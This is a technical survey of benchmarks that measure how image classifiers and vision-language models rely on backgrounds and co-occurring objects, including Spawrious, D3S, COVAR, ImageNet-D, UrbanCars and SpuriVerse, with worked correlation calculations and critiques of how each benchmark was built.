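| Shared in training by all breeds | beach | desert | beach |

The training data consist of two environments. In one, 97% of each breed's images show its own background and 3% show the shared background. In the other, the shares are 87% and 13%. Each environment has 3,168 images per breed, and no image appears in both.

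These percentages translate into correlation coefficients as follows. Let $\mu$ be the share of a breed's images that show its own background. Each breed makes up a quarter of the images, and its background appears in $\mu/4$ of them, always with that breed. The coefficient is

$$\phi = \frac{\frac{\mu}{4} - \frac{\mu}{4}\cdot\frac{1}{4}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{3}{4}\cdot\frac{\mu}{4}\left(1 - \frac{\mu}{4}\right)}} = \sqrt{\frac{3\mu}{4 - \mu}}$$

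The coefficient is 0.98 for $\mu = 0.97$ and 0.91 for $\mu = 0.87$. Pooling the two environments gives $\mu = 0.92$ and a coefficient of 0.95, somewhat higher than the 0.87 for Waterbirds.

At test time in the Easy and Hard splits, each background fills a quarter of the images and never appears with the breed it accompanied in training. The coefficient for the original pair is then

$$\phi = \frac{0 - \frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{1}{4}}{\frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{3}{4}} = -\frac{1}{3}$$

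A value of −0.33 is the lowest possible when the breed and the background each account for a quarter of the images, so the reversal is complete even though the value is much smaller in magnitude than 0.98.

The reversal of correlations is incomplete in the Medium split. Corgis appear in snow at test time, but snow never occurs in the training data. Mountains, which are paired with bulldogs in training, never appear in the test set, so that pair has no test correlation. The other three pairs still go from positive to −0.33, which satisfies the formal definition because only some pairs have to change sign.

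### What the shared background and the two environments add

In One-to-One Hard, the shared background is the beach, where all four breeds appear equally often, so a network can only classify those images by looking at the dog. Each breed has 96 such images in one environment and 412 in the other, for a total of 2,032, or 8% of the training data. Roder and Schweighofer say these images partly break the correlation, so methods such as GroupDRO and DFR can make use of them.

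The beach images in Spawrious are weaker counterexamples than the landbirds on water in Waterbirds. A landbird on water contradicts the rule that water means waterbird, but a corgi on the beach contradicts no such rule because the beach isn't correlated with any breed. No training image shows another breed in the bulldogs' jungle setting. A network could therefore learn to predict the breed from the background, such as "bulldog" for every jungle, and use the dog's appearance only on beaches. It would classify every training image correctly but misclassify every test image.

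Weighting all groups equally brings the correlation to zero on Waterbirds, which has four groups, but not on a one-to-one split of Spawrious. That split has eight training groups, four on the breeds' own backgrounds and four on the shared one. Equal weights lower $\mu$ to 50%, which still leaves a coefficient of 0.65.

Lynch and colleagues intend the change from 97% to 87% between the two environments as a signal to robustness methods that the correlation is spurious. How useful the signal is depends on the method, and for IRM it is surprisingly weak. IRM rejects a feature when the best way to use it differs between environments. In One-to-One Hard, the best way to use the background is the same in both:

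$$P(\text{bulldog} \mid \text{jungle}) = 1, \qquad P(\text{bulldog} \mid \text{beach}) = \tfrac{1}{4}$$

Only the number of images with beach backgrounds changes between training environments, so IRM does not penalize a classifier for relying on the background. It would if the exceptions placed each breed on the other breeds' backgrounds.

CORAL gets more from comparing the two environments because it penalizes features whose statistics differ between them. The breeds are equally common in both, but beaches rise from 3% of the images to 13%, so features that detect the beach should incur a penalty. Features that detect the jungle cause the problems at test time, but their penalty should be much smaller because jungles only fall from about 24% to 22%. Even if the DomainBed version of GroupDRO put all its weight on the environment with more exceptions, the share of beach images would only rise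 from 8% to 13%.

### Many-to-many correlations

Lynch and colleagues motivate the other kind of correlation with animals photographed in two places, a tundra and a savanna. Several species live in each place, so the scenery narrows down the species but doesn't identify it. In Spawrious, two breeds share two backgrounds in training, and the other two breeds share two other backgrounds. At test time, the two pairs of breeds swap backgrounds.

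For the formal definition, divide the backgrounds into sets $A_1$ and $A_2$ and the classes into sets $B_1$ and $B_2$. For $i = 1, 2$,

$$\text{corr}_{\text{train}}(\mathbb{1}[S \in A_i], \mathbb{1}[Y \in B_i]) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad \text{corr}_{\text{test}}(\mathbb{1}[S \in A_i], \mathbb{1}[Y \in B_i]) = -1$$

Unlike the one-to-one definition, this one fixes the correlation strength at its maximum. There is no shared background, and every training image follows the correlation between the sets.

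In one of the splits, bulldogs and dachshunds appear in deserts and on mountains during training, while Labradors and corgis appear on dirt and in jungles. Each pair shares its backgrounds, so the network has to learn what distinguishes a bulldog from a dachshund and a Labrador from a corgi. It doesn't have to learn what distinguishes a bulldog from a corgi, because the background is enough to separate them in training, but it needs that distinction at test time.

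Lynch and colleagues argue that many-to-many correlations have a richer structure and can't be broken down into one-to-one correlations, but their own definitions overlap. The correlation coefficient between bulldogs and deserts is +0.33 in the pooled training environments and −0.33 at test time, and because the sign changes, this split also satisfies the one-to-one definition. A better argument is that pairwise coefficients can fail to show the richer structure, since a modest 0.33 for each pair is compatible with a perfect correlation between the sets.

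The two training environments are little help here. In the released code, one environment shows bulldogs in deserts and dachshunds on mountains, and the other swaps them. A method that compares the environments can learn that a desert doesn't always mean a bulldog, but not that a desert might contain a corgi, because neither environment shows corgis in deserts. Roder and Schweighofer likewise observe that the correlation stays largely intact in the many-to-many splits.

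#### Conflicting names for the same splits

The names of the many-to-many splits are a trap for anyone comparing scores. The paper's table of splits and the released code use the same three arrangements of backgrounds but attach different levels to them:

| Bulldog and dachshund in training | Labrador and corgi in training | Level in the paper's table | Level in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| dirt, jungle | snow, beach | Easy | Hard |
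| desert, mountain | dirt, jungle | Medium | Easy |
| beach, snow | mountain, desert | Hard | Medium |

Roder and Schweighofer noticed that the table and the code disagree, and followed the code. Other parts of the paper suggest that this was the right choice. Lynch and colleagues illustrate the Hard split with a bulldog in snow that the classifier mistook for a Labrador, and explain that Labradors were paired with snow in training. This matches the Hard split in the code. In the table's version, bulldogs are paired with snow in training and would not appear in it at test time.

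The paper's text also describes Medium as the split in which each environment contains only one background from each set. In the table, Hard has that layout, and the backgrounds listed for Hard match those of Medium in the code. The most likely explanation is that the table's levels are in the wrong order.

However, the code uses all four backgrounds in each environment at every level instead of reproducing this special layout. ERM pools the environments, so the difference doesn't affect it, but it could affect IRM or CORAL. The many-to-many splits also use only one of the two sets of images, and a comment in the code lists using the full dataset as unfinished work.

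### What a classifier would score from the background alone

A classifier given only the type of background in each image predicts the breed that appeared most often with that background in training, and chooses at random when breeds tie. Its scores provide a reference point for those of real networks.

| Split | Accuracy on images like the training set | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
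|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-One Easy | 94% | 0% | 0% |
| One-to-One Medium | 94% | 6% | 0% |
| One-to-One Hard | 94% | 0% | 0% |
| Many-to-Many, all levels | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In the one-to-one splits, a classifier that uses only the background is right on the 92% of training images that show a breed with its own background, and on a quarter of the remaining 8%. In One-to-One Hard, every test background belonged to another breed in training, so this classifier gets every test image wrong. It labels a bulldog on a mountain as a dachshund, a dachshund in snow as a Labrador, and so on in a cycle through the breeds. It also fails on every test image in the Easy split, where the breeds swap backgrounds in pairs.

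The 6% in One-to-One Medium comes from the corgis in snow. The classifier never saw snow in training, so the table's figure is based on random guessing, which would get a quarter of these corgis right. A real network wouldn't guess at random. It might treat snow like the most similar background it knows, perhaps a pale beach or a mountain, and give nearly all of these corgis the same label. Average accuracy could then be anywhere from zero to 25%, depending on the label. Worst-group accuracy stays at zero because the other three breeds appear on backgrounds that the classifier associates with other breeds.

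In the many-to-many splits, the background leaves two breeds equally likely in training, so a classifier that uses only the background would be right 50% of the time. At test time, both of those breeds are wrong. A network that uses the background to narrow the choice to two breeds, and the dog to choose between them, would score 100% on images like the training set but still score zero on the test set.

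Guessing at random gives 25% on every split, so a lower score shows that something has misled the classifier. Higher scores are harder to interpret. For example, a network could score 60% on One-to-One Hard either by following the background on 40% of the images and recognizing the dog in the rest, or by ignoring the background and often confusing the breeds. The score alone doesn't distinguish these cases, but the errors help, because a network that follows the background should label dachshunds in snow as Labradors far more often than as bulldogs.

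Sampling error is a minor concern. The test groups contain 6,336 images in the one-to-one splits and 3,168 in the many-to-many splits, so the standard error of a group's accuracy is below one percentage point.

The first column of the table matters for tuning because Spawrious has no validation set in which the correlation is broken. Lynch and colleagues chose each method's settings by accuracy on held-out training images, where a classifier that saw only the background would get 94% in the one-to-one splits. This avoids tuning on group labels, but the tuning can't detect reliance on the background.

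### How the difficulty levels came about

Lynch and colleagues chose the Easy, Medium and Hard splits by experiment rather than from theory. They settled on One-to-One Easy and Many-to-Many Hard while trying out ways to build correlations, and used these two splits for early experiments and tuning. To find the other four, they ran a random search with 20 trials for each kind of correlation. They based the final choice on how an ordinary ERM classifier performed.

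Twenty trials cover a small part of the possible splits. A one-to-one split needs a different background for each of the four breeds plus a shared one, which allows 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 720 training arrangements before counting the choice of test backgrounds. For the many-to-many splits, there are 90 ways to assign two backgrounds to bulldogs and dachshunds and two others to Labradors and corgis. "Hard" therefore means hard among the splits that Lynch and colleagues tried, and there may be much harder ones.

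"Hard" also means hard for ERM, which makes the label partly circular. The search identified hard splits by their low ERM scores, so a low ERM score on a Hard split isn't independent evidence that such correlations defeat ordinary training. Some of the apparent difficulty may also be due to chance. Suppose that 20 splits were equally difficult and that ERM's accuracy varied between training runs with a standard deviation of three points. The lowest of the 20 scores would, on average, be almost six points below the mean, and a new run on the same split would probably do better. Comparisons with other methods may be slightly unfair to ERM too, since nobody searched for the splits on which GroupDRO or CORAL did worst.

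The difficulty levels differ in which breeds are paired with which backgrounds, not in correlation strength. All three one-to-one splits use correlations of 97% and 87%, and all three many-to-many splits use a perfect correlation. One split may be harder because its backgrounds are easier for a network to learn, and another because one breed is hard to recognize in a particular scene. Only the first reason involves reliance on context. In the one-to-one splits, each breed has a single background at test time, so a low score for corgis in the jungle could have either cause.

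A researcher could check this with the dataset's existing images by training a network on equal numbers from all 24 groups in one of the two sets, then testing it on images from the other. If that network recognized corgis in the jungle without trouble, the planted correlation would be the likely reason that networks trained with it fail. Researchers could also use the same images to build splits with correlation strengths of, say, 60%, 80% and 95%, keeping the breeds and backgrounds the same, and measure how reliance on context grows with the correlation. The six official splits don't allow this comparison.

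The difficulty order of the levels isn't stable. When Roder and Schweighofer reran the benchmark with a larger network, ERM did worse on One-to-One Medium than on One-to-One Hard, even though Medium is the split where the correlations are only partly reversed.

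## D3S and COVAR: testing trained models on the same objects in many backgrounds

Unlike Spawrious, D3S and COVAR can test models already trained on ordinary photographs, with no planted correlation. Both show many classes of object, each in the same set of backgrounds. Any reliance on context that they reveal was learned from those photographs, in which sharks nearly always appear in water and locomotives on rails.

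In such a test set, the background doesn't help predict the class. For each background, COVAR has the same number of images of each of its 33 classes, so a model that used only the background would be right about 3% of the time.

A baseline for these scores is hard to find because the original photographs differ from generated or edited images in more than the background.

### D3S: ImageNet classes redrawn in ten backgrounds

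D3S (Diffusion Dreamed Distribution Shifts) came out in November 2022, before Spawrious. *Invariant Learning via Diffusion Dreamed Distribution Shifts* (2022) describes a dataset of 120,000 images showing all 1,000 ImageNet classes in 10 backgrounds, with an average of 12 images per combination.

Stable Diffusion generates each D3S image from a text prompt and a guide image. A script makes the guide by shrinking an ImageNet photograph of the class and pasting the whole photograph, including its original surroundings, onto a picture of the new background. Stable Diffusion then adds noise to the guide, at a level of 0.9 on a scale where 1 would erase it, and removes the noise while following the prompt. Little more than the guide's rough layout and colours can remain, so the object in the final image is largely new. D3S therefore shows the same class, but not the same individual object, in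 ten backgrounds.

Human checkers approved 17,866 of 20,000 images (89%), and the approved images form the test set. If the unchecked images are of similar quality, about one in nine would have failed the check.

Most of the classifiers tested on the approved images scored about 10 to 15 points lower than on ImageNet, with CLIP as an exception. Unfamiliar backgrounds may have caused the drop, but generated objects can also differ from those in ImageNet. *Dataset Interfaces* (2023) shows that for some classes, Stable Diffusion prompted with the class name draws something unlike ImageNet's photographs, so a classifier trained on ImageNet does badly whatever background the prompt specifies. *CNS-Bench* (2025) also reports that this mismatch significantly lowers accuracy. It reduces the mismatch by learning a new "word" for each class from ImageNet photographs and using that word in the prompt.

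CLIP may be less sensitive to the mismatch because it learned from a much wider range of images than ImageNet contains. The versions of Stable Diffusion available at the time also used CLIP's text encoder for prompts, which might make their images easier for CLIP to recognize. Either way, the 10 to 15 points that other classifiers lost reflect more than their reliance on backgrounds.

D3S can also serve as training data because each image is labeled with both its object and its background. The method proposed with the dataset learns two sets of features, one meant to predict the object without revealing the background and the other meant to do the reverse. A penalty based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, discourages each set from carrying the other's information. Unlike Waterbirds and Spawrious, D3S has no rare or missing combinations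 of object and background, so the training data contain counterexamples for every class.

The separation was incomplete because the object features still contained information about the background. A simple classifier identified the object 82.9% of the time from the object features and only 2.4% of the time from the background features. But it also identified the background from the object features 45.6% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing among ten backgrounds.

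### COVAR: real photographs with edited backgrounds

COVAR consists of real photographs edited to change the background. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, chose 33 ImageNet classes, from African elephants to dishwashers, and used 50 photographs of each. They then used Emu2, a model that edits images according to written instructions, to place each object in 20 settings, including a living room, a desert, a railway track and a night cityscape, producing 33,000 images. They instructed Emu2 to change only the background, but this doesn't guarantee that the object's pixels stay the same. *ObjectCompose* (2024) is stricter because it uses a mask of the object to confine the generator's changes to the background.

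Agarwal and colleagues tested CLIP on these images by zero-shot classification, with all 1,000 ImageNet classes as possible answers. ViT-B/16, the version they used for most of their analysis, was on average 23.8 percentage points less accurate on these images than on the original photographs.

The drop varied widely between classes. CLIP's accuracy fell little or not at all for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, but by more than 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels. Dependence on a typical habitat could explain the result for water ouzels, which are birds that hunt in streams, but it doesn't explain why CLIP recognized sea anemones about as well in deserts and living rooms, since their habitat is equally typical. A better explanation may be that some classes have close lookalikes among the 1,000 labels, so losing a familiar background or a little detail in the object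 is enough to change CLIP's answer.

The drop for a class can also depend on the version of CLIP. For barn spiders, the drop was about 20% with ViT-B/16 and about 80% with ViT-B/32, which uses larger patches. For most classes, the results differed less between versions.

Agarwal and colleagues also listed the classes that CLIP predicted most often in each background. For railway tracks, these were locomotive, bullet train and freight car, and for deserts, Arabian camel. Much of this list could have an explanation other than reliance on backgrounds. Arabian camel is one of the 33 classes, so 50 of the 1,650 desert images do show a camel, and CLIP might simply recognize camels more often than other objects. The bullet train and freight car predictions are stronger evidence of reliance on backgrounds because neither is a COVAR class, so every such prediction is an error, probably caused by the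 railway track.

### Sorting errors by the part of the image behind them

Agarwal and colleagues developed Concept Cluster Importance to sort errors by what led the model to the wrong answer, which a drop in accuracy does not show. CLIP scores a class by comparing its internal summary of the image with its internal summary of the class name. The method groups image patches with similar features into clusters, such as the bird, the water and the rocks. It then prevents CLIP from using one cluster at a time and records how much the score falls.

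Let $s$ be the original similarity between image and class name, and $s_k$ the similarity after hiding cluster $k$. The importance of the cluster is

$$w_k = \frac{s - s_k}{\sum_j (s - s_j)}$$

Suppose the similarity between an image and "water ouzel" is 0.30, and it falls to 0.24 without the water and to 0.28 without the bird. If there are no other clusters, the water has an importance of 75% and the bird 25%.

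For each error, Agarwal and colleagues mapped these values for the wrong class that CLIP had chosen and used another model, GroundedSAM, to outline the object. They counted the error as background-driven if the map overlapped more with the background than with the object, and as object-driven otherwise. They then asked the language model GPT-4o whether the correct and predicted classes look alike. If so, they counted the object-driven error as a fine-grained confusion, such as mistaking a chimpanzee for a siamang, another ape.

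They first applied this method to CounterAnimal, a 2024 benchmark of real photographs. *SwordBench* (2026) describes it as 45 kinds of animal from the nature-observation app iNaturalist, divided into photographs with common backgrounds and with uncommon ones, such as polar bears on grass. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the division also depends on CLIP's accuracy, which guarantees that one set is easy for CLIP and the other hard. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy set and 46.6% of the hard set. Backgrounds explain little of this 14.5-point gap, since only 6.2% of errors in the easy set and 7.3% in the hard set were background-driven.

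These percentages appear to be shares of errors, not of images, because background-driven errors and fine-grained confusions together make up 67% on CounterAnimal, which is more than CLIP's error rate. If so, background-driven errors affect 2.0% of easy images and 3.4% of hard ones, and this difference accounts for only about 1.4 of the 14.5 points.

Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* by masking out the backgrounds in CounterAnimal and testing two models on what remained. The gaps between the common and uncommon sets, about 10 points for one model and 6 for the other, hardly changed. If the backgrounds had caused the gaps, masking them out should have closed the gaps, so the animals themselves must differ between the sets, perhaps in pose or visibility. Agarwal and colleagues point to flamingos, whose poses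 differ between the easy and hard photographs.

Background-driven errors make up a larger share on COVAR:

| Images | Background-driven | Fine-grained confusion | Other object-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 9.1% | 46.6% | 44.3% |
| CounterAnimal, both sets | 6.7% | 60.4% | 32.9% |
| COVAR, new backgrounds | 15.6% | 43.7% | 40.7% |
| COVAR, new backgrounds and smaller objects | 33.9% | 23.7% | 42.4% |

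The last column is 100% minus the other two. It includes cases in which another object in the picture interfered with CLIP's prediction.

These shares make it possible to estimate how much each type of error contributes to the drop of 23.8 points. CLIP's accuracy on COVAR's new backgrounds was 52.2%, so it must have been about 76% on the original photographs. Assuming that the errors on those photographs divide up as they do on ImageNet as a whole, the percentages of all images are as follows:

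| Type of error | Original photographs | New backgrounds | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background-driven | 2.2% | 7.5% | 5.3 |
| Fine-grained confusion | 11.2% | 20.9% | 9.7 |
| Other object-driven | 10.6% | 19.5% | 8.8 |
| All errors | 24.0% | 47.8% | 23.8 |

By this estimate, less than a quarter of the drop comes from errors that the method attributes to the background. Yet only the background was supposed to change. If Emu2 had left every object intact and equally visible, the new background would have caused the entire drop, regardless of what the maps highlighted. Either the editing also changed the objects, or the method misses some of the background's influence, or both. Agarwal and colleagues don't report having people check whether the edited objects were still recognizable.

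The method probably misses some of the background's influence, because it assigns each error to either the object or the background, although a prediction usually depends on both. The background should matter most when the object looks equally like two classes. Suppose a spotted cat could be a jaguar or a cheetah, and a grassland background leads the model to predict "cheetah". Most of the support for "cheetah" still comes from the cat, so the method would record an object-driven error, and GPT-4o would label it a fine-grained confusion.

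The method also counts other objects as foreground. In one of the photographs, CLIP attended to a bucket instead of the labelled object, and Agarwal and colleagues deliberately had GroundedSAM include such distractors in the object mask. The background-driven share therefore covers scenery but leaves out co-occurring objects, even though they are also part of the context.

#### Smaller objects and new viewpoints

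COVAR also contains versions of each edited image in which the object is smaller, seen from another angle, flipped, rotated, shifted or cropped, which bring the dataset to 396,000 images. Making the object smaller lowered the accuracy of ViT-B/16 to 25.0%, and changing the viewpoint lowered it to 26.1%. Although the two accuracies are almost the same, the background-driven share of errors was 33.9% for smaller objects and only 16.8% for new viewpoints.

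A small elephant on a railway track, for example, was classified as a "freight car". This agrees with Hermann and colleagues' finding that networks favour features that take up more of the image. Part of the increase may come from the method, though, because a smaller object leaves more background in the picture, so even an imprecise map will overlap with the background more.

#### Comparing versions of CLIP

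Agarwal and colleagues tested 18 CLIP-type models. On the images with new backgrounds, accuracy ranged from 47.9% to 65.2%, and the share of errors driven by the background ranged from 14.0% to 36.0%. The least accurate model, OpenAI's ViT-B/32, had the lowest share, but it made so many errors overall that background-driven errors affected about 7.3% of all images, compared with 5.5% for the most accurate model, whose share was 15.9%.

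The results only partly support the paper's conclusion that smaller patches consistently reduce reliance on backgrounds. Among models trained on DataComp-1B, the background-driven share was 23.6% with large patches and 14.2% with small ones, but for OpenAI's models of the same size it was slightly lower with large patches (14.0%) than with small ones (15.6%). Larger models were usually more accurate without having a smaller background-driven share.

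### ImageNet-D: 95.8% before filtering

*ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict COVAR. It used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate images of 113 object classes in 468 backgrounds, or 52,884 combinations, with prompts such as "A backpack in the wheat field". A larger version of CLIP, ViT-L/14, classified 95.8% of these images correctly, compared with 74.6% of the photographs in ImageNet, so the unusual backgrounds seem to have had little effect on its accuracy.

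The finished ImageNet-D benchmark is much harder because Zhang and colleagues kept only images that four models, including ViT-L/14, had all misclassified. People then checked that these images showed the right object. ViT-B/16 scored 20.6% on the 3,764 background images that remained. This low score reflects the selection more than how often backgrounds mislead CLIP. When Zhang and colleagues selected ordinary ImageNet photographs in the same way, ViT-B/16 scored only 11.1%, compared with 21.9% on ImageNet-D as a whole. The unfiltered score of 95.8% is therefore better for comparison with COVAR.

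Model size explains little of the difference between the two benchmarks. On COVAR's new backgrounds, ViT-L/14 scored 56.5%, only 4.3 points more than ViT-B/16.

The choice of classes probably matters more. ImageNet-D uses classes that also appear in ObjectNet, a set of photographs of mostly household objects such as backpacks, spatulas and chairs. COVAR includes alligator lizards and bulbuls, which are easy to confuse with the many other lizards and birds among the 1,000 ImageNet labels. Zhang and colleagues don't specify how many labels CLIP was given for the unfiltered images. If there were only 113, they would have excluded most of the similar classes that models confuse on COVAR.

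Another difference is that ImageNet-D's objects are generated, while COVAR's come from photographs. An image generator prompted for a backpack tends to draw a typical one in plain view. In photographs, backpacks may be half hidden, badly lit or seen from behind, and ImageNet's photographs are hard enough that CLIP misclassifies a quarter of them. COVAR adds new backgrounds to 1,650 original photographs, so its images keep these difficulties. Context is less likely to change a model's answer when the object is clearly visible, so the same model could ignore the background in ImageNet-D's images and rely on it in COVAR's.

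Most classifiers lost accuracy on D3S, so generated objects aren't always easy to classify. But D3S covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and for many of the class names, a generator may produce a different object from the one ImageNet labels with that name. This could account for some of the lost accuracy. Such mismatches are less likely with names such as "backpack".

The backgrounds also differ in how strongly they suggest a wrong class. A railway track suggests trains, and the labels in COVAR's test include several kinds of train. Many of ImageNet-D's 468 backgrounds may suggest none of the available labels, or may suit the object. Stable Diffusion may also have rendered some unusual backgrounds only faintly or left them out, which would make those images easier to classify. People would not have noticed this, because they checked only the images that the models got wrong.

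Finally, COVAR's editing may have damaged some objects, which couldn't happen in ImageNet-D because it has no original objects to edit. An object that Stable Diffusion drew badly would still lower the score, but with a score of 95.8%, CLIP can't have failed to recognize many objects.

The published scores don't show how much each difference contributes. Testing ViT-L/14 on both datasets with all 1,000 labels, then again with only the classes in each dataset, would take little compute and give part of the answer. If COVAR's score rose sharply with 33 labels, confusion between similar classes would explain much of the contrast.

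### When a drop in accuracy means reliance on context

A drop in accuracy is good evidence that a model relies on context when both sets of images were produced by the same process and differ only in how well the background suits the object. The drop from ImageNet to D3S does not meet this condition. The drop from the original photographs to COVAR doesn't either, because only the COVAR images were edited.

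Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) made a similar comparison in *How Far Is Too Far?*. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled the gaps, and pasted in objects from other classes. They measured how unusual each pairing was by the distance between the inserted object's class and the original photograph's class, based on how ten trained classifiers represent the 1,000 classes. Bread pasted where a pretzel had been would presumably count as close, and a submarine as distant.

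All the images are composites, so a visible seam is as likely in a close pairing as in a distant one. Across 35 models, including CLIP, accuracy was about 9 to 19 points lower for the most distant pairings than for the closest. The decline remained after Bersch and colleagues controlled for the object's size and position and for the sharpness of its edges. They warn against adding to this decline the gap in accuracy between the original photographs and the closest pairings, since cutting and pasting may account for part of that gap.

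In natural scenes, accuracy mostly fell as the pairing of object and background became more distant, but in some human environments it rose. An average drop across all backgrounds can therefore hide the ones that improve accuracy.

Even in a matched comparison, an unusual background may hide the object. Testing the object on a plain background shows whether the model can recognize it at all, and the model's errors on the unusual background show whether the scenery suggested the answer. A model that labels lizards on railway tracks as freight cars is relying on context, but the explanation is less certain if it labels them as other kinds of lizard.

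Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, turn the idea of a matched comparison into a formula. They study models that answer questions about images, and define reliance on a clue as

$$R = P(\text{error} \mid \text{misleading edit}) - P(\text{error} \mid \text{control edit})$$

To measure reliance on scene context, they erase an object, leave the things that usually accompany it, and ask the model whether the object is present. As a control, they ask about an unrelated object that is also absent from the same edited image. Any general confusion from the editing should affect both answers and cancel out. In a check on two models, edits that should have made no difference changed the answers only about a tenth as much as erasing the object did. This measure of reliance also predicted which models would report absent objects in unedited photographs, so it captures more than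 a reaction to edited images.

COVAR already contains the images for a similar test. Its 20 settings include familiar and unfamiliar places for many of its classes, such as a swamp and a living room for bullfrogs, or a desert and an ocean for Arabian camels. Emu2 edited all of these images, so the difference in accuracy between familiar and unfamiliar settings would be a better estimate of CLIP's reliance on backgrounds than the 23.8 points.

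## SpuriVerse: generated images with and without a co-occurring object

A co-occurring object, such as the person holding a tennis racket, is part of the context. An experimenter can test reliance on the object by removing it and leaving the background unchanged, whereas testing reliance on a background means replacing it with another, because every photograph has one.

Objects also cause problems that scenery mostly doesn't. A person may hide part of the racket, and a wrong answer could then reflect poor visibility. Also, if a classifier must give one label to a picture of a tennis player, "person" isn't really wrong.

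### Varying the correlation in real photographs

Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, asked about one object at a time, which avoided the problem of several valid answers. They used COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with hand-outlined objects. A network trained on COCO detected 86.6% of tennis rackets in photographs with people, but only 41.2% in photographs without them. When Plumb and colleagues covered the people, but not the racket, with grey boxes, the network's answer changed 63% of the time.

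They then varied the correlation strength for 13 pairs of objects. For each pair, they drew training sets of 2,000 photographs in which each object appeared half the time. Between training sets, they changed $p$, the probability that the main object is present given that the other object is, from 0.025 to 0.975. Because each object appears in half the images, the correlation coefficient is

$$\phi = 2p - 1$$

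and runs from −0.95 to 0.95. At the low end, the other object is a sign that the main object is absent.

For eight of the pairs, accuracy on test images with no correlation fell further the closer $p$ was to 0 or 1. The network therefore learned to use one object as evidence against another as well as for it. For the other five pairs, accuracy fell little or not at all as $p$ approached 1. Plumb and colleagues left these five out of their comparison of robustness methods, so the averages cover only pairs for which the correlation had an effect.

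A network can also rely on a co-occurring object that isn't correlated with the class. Among about 2,700 pairs of objects in the full COCO dataset, Plumb and colleagues found 29 for which hiding one object changed the network's answer about the other at least 40% of the time. One of these pairs was person and toothbrush, even though people appear in 54% of the photographs with toothbrushes, the same share as in all photographs. A toothbrush is a small stick, and a hand or mouth may help the network recognize it. Plumb and colleagues conclude that a correlation is neither sufficient nor necessary for this reliance.

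### UrbanCars: a background and an object together

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) correlated a car's class with both its background and a nearby object. Each image in their dataset, UrbanCars, is a composite with a car in the centre and the other object to its right. The classes are urban cars, such as sedans, and country cars, such as trucks. Urban cars usually appear in scenes such as alleys, beside objects such as fire hydrants and stop signs, while country cars usually appear on forest or field roads beside animals such as cows.

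The background and the object each match the class in 95% of training images. Li and colleagues set the two independently, so both match in 90.25% of images, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%. In the test set, neither is correlated with the class.

ERM reached 97.6% accuracy on the training mix. The table shows how many points accuracy dropped from that level when the background, the object or both did not match the car. GroupDRO's drops are measured from its own accuracy on the training mix.

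| Method | Background doesn't match | Object doesn't match | Neither matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| GroupDRO, background labels only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| GroupDRO, object labels only | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| GroupDRO, both labels | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

With ERM, the drop when neither matches is far larger than the other two drops combined. *Peel, Don't Whack* offers an explanation based on a simplified linear model. Each clue has a strength equal to the logarithm of its odds of being right, which is $\log(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.94$ for both the background and the object. Let $s_c$, $s_b$ and $s_o$ be the strengths of the car, the background and the object. If only the background is misleading, the model is right when

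$$s_c + s_o - s_b > 0$$

The background and object cancel out, which leaves the car to decide. If both are misleading, the condition becomes

$$s_c - s_o - s_b > 0$$

The odds against the correct class are now 19 × 19 = 361 to 1, so the car must indicate its class correctly more than 99.7% of the time to outweigh them.

The same model explains why GroupDRO with only background labels increases reliance on the object. A matching background could previously cancel out a misleading object, but once the network ignores the background, the car alone has to outweigh that object. Accuracy still improves on images in which neither matches, because the network now ignores one of the two misleading clues.

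UrbanCars has a fixed correlation strength, so it can't be used to measure how a model's reliance on the correlation changes with its strength. But an experimenter can remove the object exactly, because the original background is available from before the object was pasted in. *Inference Dynamics* uses this background to make pairs of images that differ only where the object was.

No generated dataset appears to repeat the COCO experiment by varying the training correlation between a class and a co-occurring object. SpuriVerse is the closest in subject, but it does not set a training correlation.

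### How SpuriVerse finds and confirms a misleading cue

SpuriVerse tests vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue that a skewed training set is a poor way to test models that have already learned from vast collections of images and text. Labelling every possible cue in those collections would also be impractical. They therefore started with the models' errors and looked for the cues that caused them.

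To build SpuriVerse, researchers gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions from four existing benchmarks, and it got 11,225 wrong. They then asked GPT-4o which misleading cues might explain each error. The prompt stated that a spurious correlation was the most likely cause, which encourages the model to report one whether or not it exists. This step left 1,717 candidates. Two of the researchers reviewed them, corrected the suggested cues where necessary, and kept 194.

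For each of the 194 cases, a language model wrote two short scene descriptions with the same correct answer, one with the cue and one without. Suppose a model misclassifies a sunny scene as rainy because someone is holding an umbrella. Both descriptions would specify a sunny day, but only one would mention an umbrella. Stable Diffusion Ultra generated ten images from each description, and people checked that the images matched. The 3,880 images cost $310.40, or eight cents each.

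Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max on both sets of images. They kept a cue if, for at least one model $f$,

$$\text{Acc}_f(\text{without cue}) - \text{Acc}_f(\text{with cue}) \geq 30\%$$

This left 124 cues. For each cue, the finished benchmark contains the original photograph and the ten generated images that include the cue, for a total of 1,364 questions.

Only 41 of the 124 cues in SpuriVerse are co-occurring objects, such as ski poles that lead a model to say a walking person is skiing. In the largest category, with 46 cues, the most prominent thing in the picture draws attention away from what the question is about. Other cues involve appearance, such as a mannequin that looks like a real person. An overall score on SpuriVerse therefore measures more than reliance on context.

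### What the with-and-without test can show

The with-and-without test supports a causal reading because Yang and colleagues changed the cue while keeping the correct answer the same. Proposed explanations can also fail the test, as 70 of the 194 did. The test provides much better evidence than GPT-4o's own account of its errors.

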